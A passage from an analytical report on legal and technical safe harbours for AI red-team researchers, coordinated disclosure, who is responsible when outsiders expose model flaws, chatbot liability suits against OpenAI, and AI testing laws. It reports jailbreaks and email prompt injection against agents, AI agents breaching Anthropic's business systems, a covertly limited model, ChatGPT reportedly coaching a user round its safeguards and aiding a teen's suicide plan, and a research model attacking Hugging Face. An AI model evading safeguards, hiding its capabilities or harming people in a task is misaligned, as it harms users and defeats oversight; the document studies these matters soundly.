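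The proposal has two parts because a promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from closing an account. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to use either of the two US laws above to sue anyone who follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would state that the research was done in good faith.

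Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer independent review of requests for access, explain suspensions, hear appeals, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to use possible harm to the company from the results as a reason to limit research.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete every copy.

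The most important condition is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. Longpre and colleagues objected that this lets a company withdraw its protection just when a researcher has embarrassed it. They wanted protection to depend on what the researcher did, which a court could judge afterwards, rather than on who the researcher was or whether the company liked the result.

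No company can promise researchers that they won't be prosecuted, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images, even for a test. The paper leaves this problem to governments.

### What developers promise

After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", going further than Google, Anthropic or Meta had at the time. But OpenAI's terms of use, as revised in December 2024, also forbid bypassing its safety measures, so a researcher still has to trust that the exception will override the rule. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the authors' summary of the proposal, noted that it was still somewhat unclear which research was protected.

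Other developers have been more restrictive. Meta's safe harbour in 2024 covered only security research. Google opened a bug bounty for its AI products in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks, asking people to report them through the products' feedback tools instead. In its 2025 rules, xAI barred users from bypassing Grok's safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or had the company's permission. That rule is clear, but it excludes people who test without an agreement.

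Anthropic's position is easier to examine because the full text of its bug-bounty policy is public. The version that Anthropic published on HackerOne on 7 May 2026 compares with the proposal as follows:

| | Longpre and colleagues | Anthropic's policy, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any unwanted behaviour of the model | Infrastructure and code, with jailbreaks out of scope |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Anthropic, at its sole discretion |
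| Lawsuits | No lawsuits, and a waiver of conflicting terms | No lawsuits |
| Account bans | Explanation, appeal and reinstatement | No promise |
| When the researcher may publish | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | After written confirmation from Anthropic |

The policy is better than the table suggests. Anthropic generally presumes that researchers who follow the rules are acting in good faith. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and supports researchers' right to publish in principle. It gives an email address for jailbreaks, and in June it opened the separate HackerOne programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable. But two years after the proposal, Anthropic still had the sole discretion that the researchers objected to most. Someone who emailed a biology jailbreak in May couldn't tell from this policy whether the promise not to sue applied.

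Since January 2026, HackerOne has offered a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. It would save researchers from comparing each developer's terms, but it binds only the companies that adopt it.

A researcher also needs the model to behave normally during a test. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it had secretly limited how well the model would help with AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that it gave up the secrecy within about a day. A refusal at least shows a tester that a safeguard is at work, but with a hidden limit, the tester might publish a low score and never learn that the model could have done better.

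### The same prompt from two people

Developers have good reason to be wary. A researcher checking whether a model will explain how to culture a dangerous virus has to ask it, and may use the same prompt as someone who wants the virus. In that case, a filter that reads only the prompt cannot distinguish between them.

Asking people who they are doesn't help unless lying is difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 accounts send such prompts and 20 of them belong to researchers. If the developer exempts anyone who ticks a box marked "researcher", all 20 will tick it, and so might half of the other 980. Only 20 of the 510 exempt accounts, or 4%, would then belong to researchers. If a university has to vouch for each person instead, perhaps 15 researchers and one impostor would qualify, so 94% of the exempt accounts would belong to researchers. But the five researchers without a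 university would get no exemption, and Southen would probably have been among them.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities and nonprofits choose researchers and take responsibility for what they do. They also proposed an appeals process for people who get banned anyway. They warned that a company could defeat the idea by choosing only a few friendly partners.

Developers already vet some users. In October, Anthropic widened access to versions of Claude with reduced safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That programme is for security teams that use Claude to look for flaws in other software, but researchers looking for flaws in Claude's own safeguards need those safeguards left on.

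Even a record of reporting flaws isn't proof of good faith. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes an attacker linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters. He claimed to have been paid bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 by two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, he would have passed most simple checks for being a researcher. He also seems to have gathered other people's bug reports to help plan his attacks.

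The same report includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for advanced biology that could also have helped with weapons. In one from May, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. It did not name the scientists, their institutions, their countries or most of the organisms, partly because it wasn't sure what the scientists were trying to do, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

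Anthropic had evidence besides the prompts. It said the scientists had bypassed its blocks on certain countries and disguised the purpose of their work to evade its safeguards. Both are suspicious, but both have innocent explanations. A scientist in a blocked country has to hide her location to use Claude at all, and one whose legitimate questions keep triggering a filter may start to phrase them differently.

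These people were using the model rather than testing it, but a red-teamer could easily look the same, since disguising the purpose of a request is one of the oldest jailbreaks. Anthropic seems to have handled its uncertainty sensibly. It could restore an account banned by mistake, but it could hardly undo the damage of publicly linking a virologist to biological weapons. So it banned accounts on weaker evidence than it would have needed to accuse anyone publicly. Researchers would have more reason to accept such bans if someone outside the company heard the appeals.

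The difficulty is also a much stronger argument against the technical safe harbour than against the legal one. If a developer exempts the wrong account from its filters, an attacker may get instructions that nobody can take back. A promise not to sue doesn't give attackers that access, because the developer can still block every prompt, and the promise doesn't cover anyone who misuses the answers. Developers could offer testers that promise immediately, at very little risk.

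### Cathedral and Anthropic

An argument about bug-bounty rules broke out in October 2026 over Anthropic's business systems. It did not involve jailbreaks, and nobody got past Claude's safeguards.

On 26 October, The Washington Post reported on a draft of findings by Cathedral, a security startup that four former staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had founded a few months earlier. Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems, through ordinary software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

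Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got into a "limited set" of these systems. It said the agents had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, though they had exposed some customers' contact and account details. The company said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the same vulnerabilities. Anadolu Ajansı's *Birkaç aylık şirketin, Anthropic'in iç verilerine 12 saatten kısa sürede sızdığı bildirildi* adds that federal authorities knew about the incident.

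Anthropic then said the startup Cathedral had broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and had not disclosed all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

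Chowdhary describes the test as taking place under Anthropic's own disclosure programme. Such a programme authorises only what its rules allow, so Cathedral could have started with permission and then gone beyond it. The rules in the May policy are specific enough to check, if they still applied in October:

| Rule | What is known |
|---|---|
| Go no further than needed to prove the flaw | The agents reached several kinds of records; Cathedral says this was the minimum |
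| Don't read messages, except by accident | Cathedral's draft describes what some Slack messages were about |
| Don't keep any data | Unclear |
| Don't tell anyone before Anthropic confirms in writing | The Post had the draft; whether Anthropic had confirmed is unclear |

The Slack messages look worst for Cathedral. A person or an agent has to read at least part of a message to know that it is about an unreleased model. That might still have been an accident, particularly if an agent opened everything it could reach, but a company that sends agents into somebody else's systems is responsible for telling them when to stop. Logs showing how many messages the agents opened, and what Cathedral kept, would do much to settle whether it was an accident.

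The two sides also disagree about how hard the break-in was. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days failing to get into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers' products. If so, "12 hours" describes only the part that worked. That is still alarming, because the next attacker could go straight to the suppliers.

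Neither company was a neutral judge of the risk. Cathedral sells AI security tools, has contracts with at least three federal agencies, and had raised $160 million from investors who would welcome the news that it had broken into Anthropic. Anthropic was less than four weeks from its first day of trading on the stock market. An unnamed Trump official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. That worry is reasonable, but the break-in doesn't show that Cathedral could have reached the model weights, which a developer should protect much more carefully than its sales software.

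Anthropic's complaint about the rules may well be right, and it had good grounds for its statement about what the agents had not reached. But under its own policy, Anthropic decides whether Cathedral acted in good faith, and therefore whether the promise not to sue applies. A panel chosen by both sides, or by HackerOne, would be a more convincing judge.

### Subpoenas to critics

A company can also put pressure on people who have never tested its models. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to several nonprofits that had criticised its plan to change from a nonprofit structure. One was Encode, a small AI policy group. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. In it, OpenAI asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students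 and former OpenAI employees.

At the time, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop the change. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether OpenAI's critics were coordinating with Musk. He called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode said Musk had not funded it.

OpenAI's question about money was fair because Encode had chosen to take a side in court. It is less clear why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53, a bill Encode had supported that became California's frontier AI law. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog that had taken no part in the case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know about everyone he had talked to about its restructuring, including journalists. A list of donors would have answered the question about Musk's funding.

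OpenAI may have done only what its lawyers thought necessary, but a subpoena can frighten people even if the company didn't intend it to. A group with a handful of employees has to find a lawyer and search its files, and its sources learn that OpenAI may read what they wrote. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed wouldn't help, because it covers lawsuits over research, and a subpoena can reach someone who isn't being sued. By contrast, OpenAI's accusation that The New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT was about something the newspaper had done to the model.

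### What good faith requires

Security researchers worked out most of their duties before language models existed, and the main ones carry over with some changes.

A tester should collect no more than is needed to prove the flaw. In a company's network, that means stopping at the first record that shows unauthorized access is possible. With a jailbreak, it means stopping once the model has clearly begun to give forbidden help, before collecting the full instructions. That can leave it unclear whether the help was dangerous, since a confident answer about a nerve agent may be wrong. The developer will want to know, but the tester can leave that to the developer, which can rerun the prompt and has, or can hire, chemists to check the result.

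The tester should then tell the developer privately, with enough detail to reproduce the failure. Other developers may need to know too. Anthropic explicitly allows researchers to report similar flaws to other organisations, but it bans them from telling third parties about the original flaw, which could make such a report difficult to write.

Coordinated disclosure also gives the maker time to repair the flaw before anyone publishes it. The customary period is 90 days, but AI has made that seem long. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company will allow 30 days for serious flaws it finds in other people's software and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic argues that models can now help write the repairs, and that once one model has found a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It makes exceptions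 for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

Outside researchers who report flaws in Anthropic's products get no such deadline. They must wait for its written confirmation, however long that takes, while Anthropic will give a volunteer who maintains free software 30 days. If Anthropic is right that flaws can no longer be kept secret for 90 days, that must also apply to flaws in its own products. It should be able to meet a 30-day limit, since it had a new classifier for Fable ready less than three weeks after the government's order.

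A flaw reported privately can go unfixed if there is no deadline. The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced to connect AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that the five flaws the firm had made public all had fixes, while many of those it had reported only in private were still waiting. This doesn't prove that publicity produced the fixes, because researchers often wait for a fix before they publish. Deadlines also need some flexibility. Anthropic admitted that it had let serious flaws in other people's software go past 90 days without publishing them, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

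Waiting to publish protects people who have downloaded a model's weights only if they can add their own filter in the meantime. Even after waiting long enough, a tester can withhold the working prompt and publish what kind of request got through and how often.

The tester must also keep other people out of the experiment. To test whether a hidden instruction in an email can hijack an AI agent, they should send the email to their own agent, with an inbox of invented messages. Testing on a stranger's agent might give a more realistic result, but the stranger never agreed to take part and could lose real emails.

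## Who is responsible for a failure that an outsider exposes?

Even if a tester follows every disclosure rule, a stranger may copy the published method and use it to hurt someone. The developer may then say that the tester or the stranger is responsible. Whether that is true depends on what the developer means by "responsible."

### Four meanings of "responsible"

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a ship's captain to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He said the storms were responsible, but a court held him criminally responsible. Most people follow the story without noticing that the word's meaning changes.

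A person can be responsible for a model's failure in four senses. They caused the harm if it would not have happened without them. They had a duty to prevent it if their job, or their control over the danger, required them to act. They deserve blame if they fell short of that duty without a good excuse. They are legally liable if a court can punish them or make them pay.

A person or company can cause a harm, deserve blame for it, or be legally liable for it, and any one of these can be true without the others. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak may be one cause of a later crime and deserve no blame for it. A company that sells a faulty kettle may have to pay for a customer's burns even though it checked the kettle carefully. An official may deserve blame for approving a dangerous product even though the law protects him from being sued.

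Microsoft distinguished cause from blame after its chatbot Tay failed. It said that a coordinated attack had caused the failure, but that it should have foreseen the possibility. Developers who blame an outsider usually have good evidence that the outsider helped cause the failure, but they need a further argument to show that the outsider is to blame.

### Why the developer usually comes first

The main argument for holding the developer responsible begins with the fact that the weakness existed before the researcher found it. A jailbreak works because the model already responds to certain inputs in a certain way. If the researcher had never looked, the weakness would still have been there for someone else to find.

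The developer could also foresee that people would attack the model. It can hardly deny this if it hired red-teamers, and developers often report in system cards how many attacks got through. A developer that skipped testing would gain little by claiming it didn't know, because negligence generally depends on what a reasonable company should have known.

The last part of the argument comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the total of the harm from accidents and the expense of preventing them. It should therefore generally make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without being ordered to.

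Suppose a flaw in a hosted model would do harm worth 100 if nobody acted. The numbers are invented:

| Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a filter | 5 | 80 | 75 |
| Possible victims improve their own defences | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Researchers keep quiet | 1 | 10 | 9 |

If the developer has to pay for the harm, it will spend 5 to avoid paying 80. If researchers have to pay, they will keep quiet, and most of the harm will happen anyway because other people will find the flaw. Their silence also causes harm of its own, because customers never learn that they should be careful.

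Calabresi's argument is about who should pay, and it doesn't prove that the developer did anything wrong. It also depends on when the precaution is taken. A developer is the cheapest avoider before it publishes its model's weights, but it may not be afterwards.

### What developers can say in reply

Developers can rightly answer that publishing a working method creates a new danger, even though the flaw is old. A weakness does less harm per day when three people know about it than when thirty thousand do, and the researcher chose to make it public. But the total harm also depends on how long the flaw stays open.

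Suppose attackers who find an unpublished flaw by themselves use it once a month, and the developer, under no pressure, takes a year to fix it. That makes 12 attacks. If a researcher publishes the method, there might be 20 attacks a month, but an embarrassed developer might fix the flaw in two weeks, which makes 10. Publishing then prevents harm overall, although investigators could trace nearly all 10 attacks to the researcher's post. If the fix takes a month, there are 20 attacks and publishing was a mistake. The objection is therefore strongest where a fix is slow or impossible, and weaker where the researcher withholds the working prompt.

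A second reply is that the attacker made a free choice. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found that lawyers and ordinary people tend to stop tracing causes back once they reach someone's free, deliberate and informed act. If a man poisons his neighbour, we don't usually say that the chemist who sold him the poison killed her.

The attacker deserves most of the blame, but a developer can also be at fault without making the attacker less guilty. A burglar is just as guilty if the caretaker left the front door unlocked, and the caretaker was still careless, because somebody might walk in. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of American law that judges often follow, a crime doesn't excuse someone whose conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. Developers build safeguards against people who want to do harm, so an attacker's bad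 intentions can't by themselves excuse a developer who built those safeguards carelessly.

Free choice also describes some cases poorly. A person makes no choice when their AI agent obeys a hidden instruction in an email. A distressed child who keeps talking to a chatbot does make a choice, but hardly the free and informed kind that Hart and Honoré had in mind.

Developers can rightly say that nobody can stop every misuse. This is a good defence against blame, because a duty of care requires reasonable precautions, not perfect ones. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. By that test, a developer that took every precaution worth its cost has not been careless, even if someone later breaks its model.

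A careful developer may still have to pay, since some kinds of liability don't require carelessness. Developers can fairly object that if they had to pay for every crime committed with a general-purpose tool, they might stop offering the tool to people who need it. Anthropic's repaired filter for Fable 5 already blocked some legitimate defensive work, and making the company pay for every successful attack would push it to block more.

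### The misuse defence

Product liability is the main area of law in which a company may have to pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. A maker is generally liable when its defective product injures someone. In California, a design counts as defective if the plaintiff proves that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It also counts as defective if the plaintiff proves that the design caused the harm and the maker then fails to show that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

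The maker can argue that the injured person misused the product, but makers have to expect some misuse. People stand on chairs to reach shelves, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may well be defective, even if its maker intended it only for sitting. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was careless but foreseeable, the jury can reduce the compensation by the user's share of the fault.

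If a developer's terms of service forbid customers to bypass its safeguards, the developer will find it hard to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable, because the rule shows that it expected some of them to try. The rule may still help the developer argue that it gave a warning or that the user was partly at fault.

A plaintiff also has to show that the defect caused the injury. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, discusses the usual test, which is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct doesn't have to be the only factor, so a company can't avoid liability just by showing that the user had other reasons to act.

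### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He was a ChatGPT user, not a tester, but OpenAI told his parents that he had got around the safeguards, which is much the same answer developers have given testers.

His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They said Adam had begun by asking for help with homework and later confided in the chatbot, which discussed methods of suicide with him and helped him plan his death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they called this "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" in their complaint. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

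In a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, which is helping to bring the case, the family said they expected to prove that OpenAI's own safety team had objected to releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used. If they can, the case is partly about the company overriding its safety team's warning.

In November, OpenAI answered that the harm, to the extent that anything had caused it, was due to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by Futurism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company also said that he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past the filters, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

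The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". He said in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", even accusing Adam of breaking its terms by the way he talked to ChatGPT. OpenAI said the family had quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the court needed the full picture, including "difficult facts" about his mental health and life. It gave the court the complete transcripts under seal.

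The list of misuses is partly a legal formality, although it sounds callous. A defendant that leaves a defence out of its answer to a lawsuit may lose the right to use it, so lawyers tend to include every defence they can think of. This also explains how OpenAI could call the same use both forbidden by its rules and unforeseeable.

"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in the list. OpenAI had a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm, filters to enforce it, and monitoring that, according to the complaint, flagged Adam repeatedly. An automatic flag doesn't mean that an employee read the conversation, and OpenAI could say that nobody there knew about him. But the defence depends on what the company could have foreseen, and building a system to detect self-harm shows that it foresaw this kind of use.

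The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because they suggest that a safeguard was working at least some of the time. They would be much weaker evidence if ChatGPT gave a helpline number in one message and helped with a plan in the next. To decide, a jury would need to read the transcripts, not just the totals each side has chosen to publish. The two figures in the complaint are also hard to compare, since one counts only the messages that OpenAI's system flagged and the other counts every mention by the chatbot.

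OpenAI's argument about causation may be stronger than its argument about misuse. If Adam was already at serious risk, a jury might doubt that ChatGPT was a substantial factor. But these safeguards are meant for people at serious risk.

### Where the cases stand

In February 2026 a California court put Raine and 11 other cases against OpenAI before one judge in San Francisco, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families and OpenAI were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If Judge Ethan Schulman agreed with OpenAI, the families would lose their product-liability claims and would probably have to prove that OpenAI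 was careless.

A federal judge in Florida had considered the same question in May 2025, in a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the death of a 14-year-old. She let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The case then settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, is one of the newest plaintiffs in San Francisco. He alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as a mentor in philosophy and romanticised death. When Mathias died, OpenAI had already been answering a lawsuit from Adam Raine's parents over their son's death for months. Whatever OpenAI could have foreseen before Adam's death, each new case weakens the claim that such use is unforeseeable.

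Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported on the first lawsuit to connect a chatbot to a homicide. The estate of a woman in Greenwich, Connecticut, brought it after her son killed her and himself. She had no part in his conversations with the chatbot, so she can't have misused it. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That decision was about overlap with state court cases and doesn't indicate who will win.

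OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That answer would be harder to give about Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June, but the shooter opened another. The provincial government alleges that staff recommended telling the police and that OpenAI's leaders refused, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. A company that reported every flagged account would swamp the police and expose many harmless people, so OpenAI needed some threshold for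 reporting. If the allegation is true, though, its own specialists thought this account met it.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI asked the court that month to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument is about where to hold the trial and doesn't answer the negligence claim.

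On 3 December the judge ordered that most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be made public on 8 December, withholding those about weapons and explosives for now. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) also cites a report in Mother Jones magazine that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get round its safeguards. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI will struggle to blame the user for a bypass that ChatGPT suggested.

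A misuse defence is even less useful against the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October. Their main complaint is that the company told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also allege that some safeguards are easy to get round and that OpenAI rushed out models with too little safety testing. A company accused of overstating its safeguards gains little by showing that somebody deliberately got past them, because the safeguards were supposed to prevent that. Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

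### One flaw, four steps

None of these cases involves an outside researcher, so an invented one is more useful for dividing up responsibility.

An external evaluator tests a model before release and misses a flaw, and a government official approves the launch. A researcher later finds a prompt that gets the hosted model to help break into hospital computers, and reports it privately to the company. The company confirms the flaw but does nothing for three months, for no good reason. The researcher then publishes the prompt. A stranger uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured.

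The table uses percentages because a jury dividing fault has to. The percentages are rough judgements, and other people would choose different ones. The first three rows show the shares if an attacker who had found the flaw independently did the same harm at the point each row describes. The evaluator and the official each get 2% in every row, and the attacker gets the rest, which is always more than half.

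| Latest step | Developer, hosted model | Researcher, hosted model | Developer, downloadable weights | Researcher, downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher reports the flaw | 20% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| The company delays | 36% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| The researcher publishes | 40% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| A stranger copies the method | 32% | 10% | 27% | 15% |

On the day an outsider reports a flaw in a hosted model, the developer is to blame only for what it should have found or prevented before release. If it tested well, even 20% of the blame may be too much. The report gives the developer a more specific duty, which is to fix the flaw, because it now knows about it and can fix it for every customer at once. If it still hasn't done so three months later, it has no excuse, and its share of the blame rises sharply. Publishing the flaw makes the repair urgent, and each day of delay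 after that is worse than the one before.

The researcher bears no share of the responsibility until somebody uses what she published, because an attacker who found the prompt himself would have done the same harm without her post. Once a stranger copies her prompt, she is one of the causes of the harm, and she could have described the flaw without printing the working prompt. Her share would be close to zero if she had left the prompt out, but it might exceed the developer's if she had published it on the first day without telling the company.

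The developer's share falls from 40% to 32% in the last row even though the developer behaved no better. This happens because the shares must add up to 100%, so they shouldn't be read as a measure of how badly each party behaved.

For downloadable weights, the developer starts with a larger share of the responsibility because it chose a release it couldn't reverse. For the same reason, the delay adds little to that share, though the developer should still warn people who have copies and stop distributing the flawed version. The researcher's share is larger at the end because her post won't lead to a repair that reaches everyone. A company that downloaded the weights and runs the model for its own customers should also take some responsibility if it ignored the warning, because it can add a filter more easily than anyone else.

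The evaluator's share is small because missing a flaw isn't in itself a failure of duty. A tester with ten working days will miss things. The evaluator's share should rise if it skipped a test it had agreed to do, or if it told the public that the model was safe when its testers had only failed to break it. If the evaluator found the flaw and the developer ignored the finding, the evaluator's share would go to the developer. An injured patient might struggle to sue the evaluator anyway. California's Supreme Court held in 1992 that accountants who audit a company generally owe a duty of care to that client and not to everyone who relies on the audit. But that case was about lost money, and courts tend to be stricter about physical injury.

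The official's blame depends on what he knew. If he read an honest summary that contained nothing alarming, he deserves almost none. If he approved the model despite a warning like the one AISI gave about Fable 5, he might deserve more than the evaluator. In either case he is unlikely to pay damages, because US law protects the federal government from most lawsuits over officials' policy judgements. His approval wouldn't normally clear the developer, since a company usually can't avoid liability just by showing that it met the government's minimum standard.

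A party can also owe a larger share of the damages than its share of the blame. Suppose the patient has lost $1 million in wages and medical costs, a jury adds $2 million for pain, and the attacker has disappeared. In California, each party liable for negligence can be required to pay all of the lost wages and medical costs, but only its own percentage of the damages for pain. The developer of the hosted model, with 32% of the blame, could therefore owe $1.64 million of the $3 million. Calabresi would probably not object, because the developer was the cheapest avoider.

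The same rule could make the researcher owe $1.2 million for her 10%, if a court held her liable at all. She would have a serious argument that the US Constitution protects publishing true information. But a developer's promise not to sue her wouldn't help, because the patient would be the one suing.

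## What testing do laws and agreements require?

As of December 2026, no US statute requires developers to get an official's approval before releasing a language model, so the official in the hospital example is mostly hypothetical. Developers work under a European regulation, a few state laws that deal mainly with what they must publish, and several agreements with the White House. Some developers have promised the White House more outside testing than California's law requires.

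### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. They must also reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

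The Act requires red-teaming but lets a company do it in-house. The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers testing.

Under that chapter, a company uses qualified independent evaluators as well as its own staff. It can skip the outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. The second exception is sensible while good evaluators are scarce, but a company may also find nobody because it offers poor terms.

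The company then gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the day of release. The public gets at most a summary. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so Europeans can start using a model before any official has read the report. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

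These duties apply only when a company puts a model on the European market, so they probably didn't cover the research model that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026 and relies on disclosure. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

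*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law, explains the reasoning. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. It also gives legislators evidence for later rules. This is reasonable when nobody knows what good rules would be, but the report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its evaluation system. Until it does, a company that follows its own thin framework has little to fear.

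SB 53 covers models that only a company's own staff use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries.

If a developer breaks the law, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the state can't stop a release. The maximum European fine is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in annual sales. A company that expects to earn $5 million a day from a new model would lose more by delaying its release a day than by paying California's maximum fine for one violation, not counting harm to its reputation or later lawsuits.

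New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

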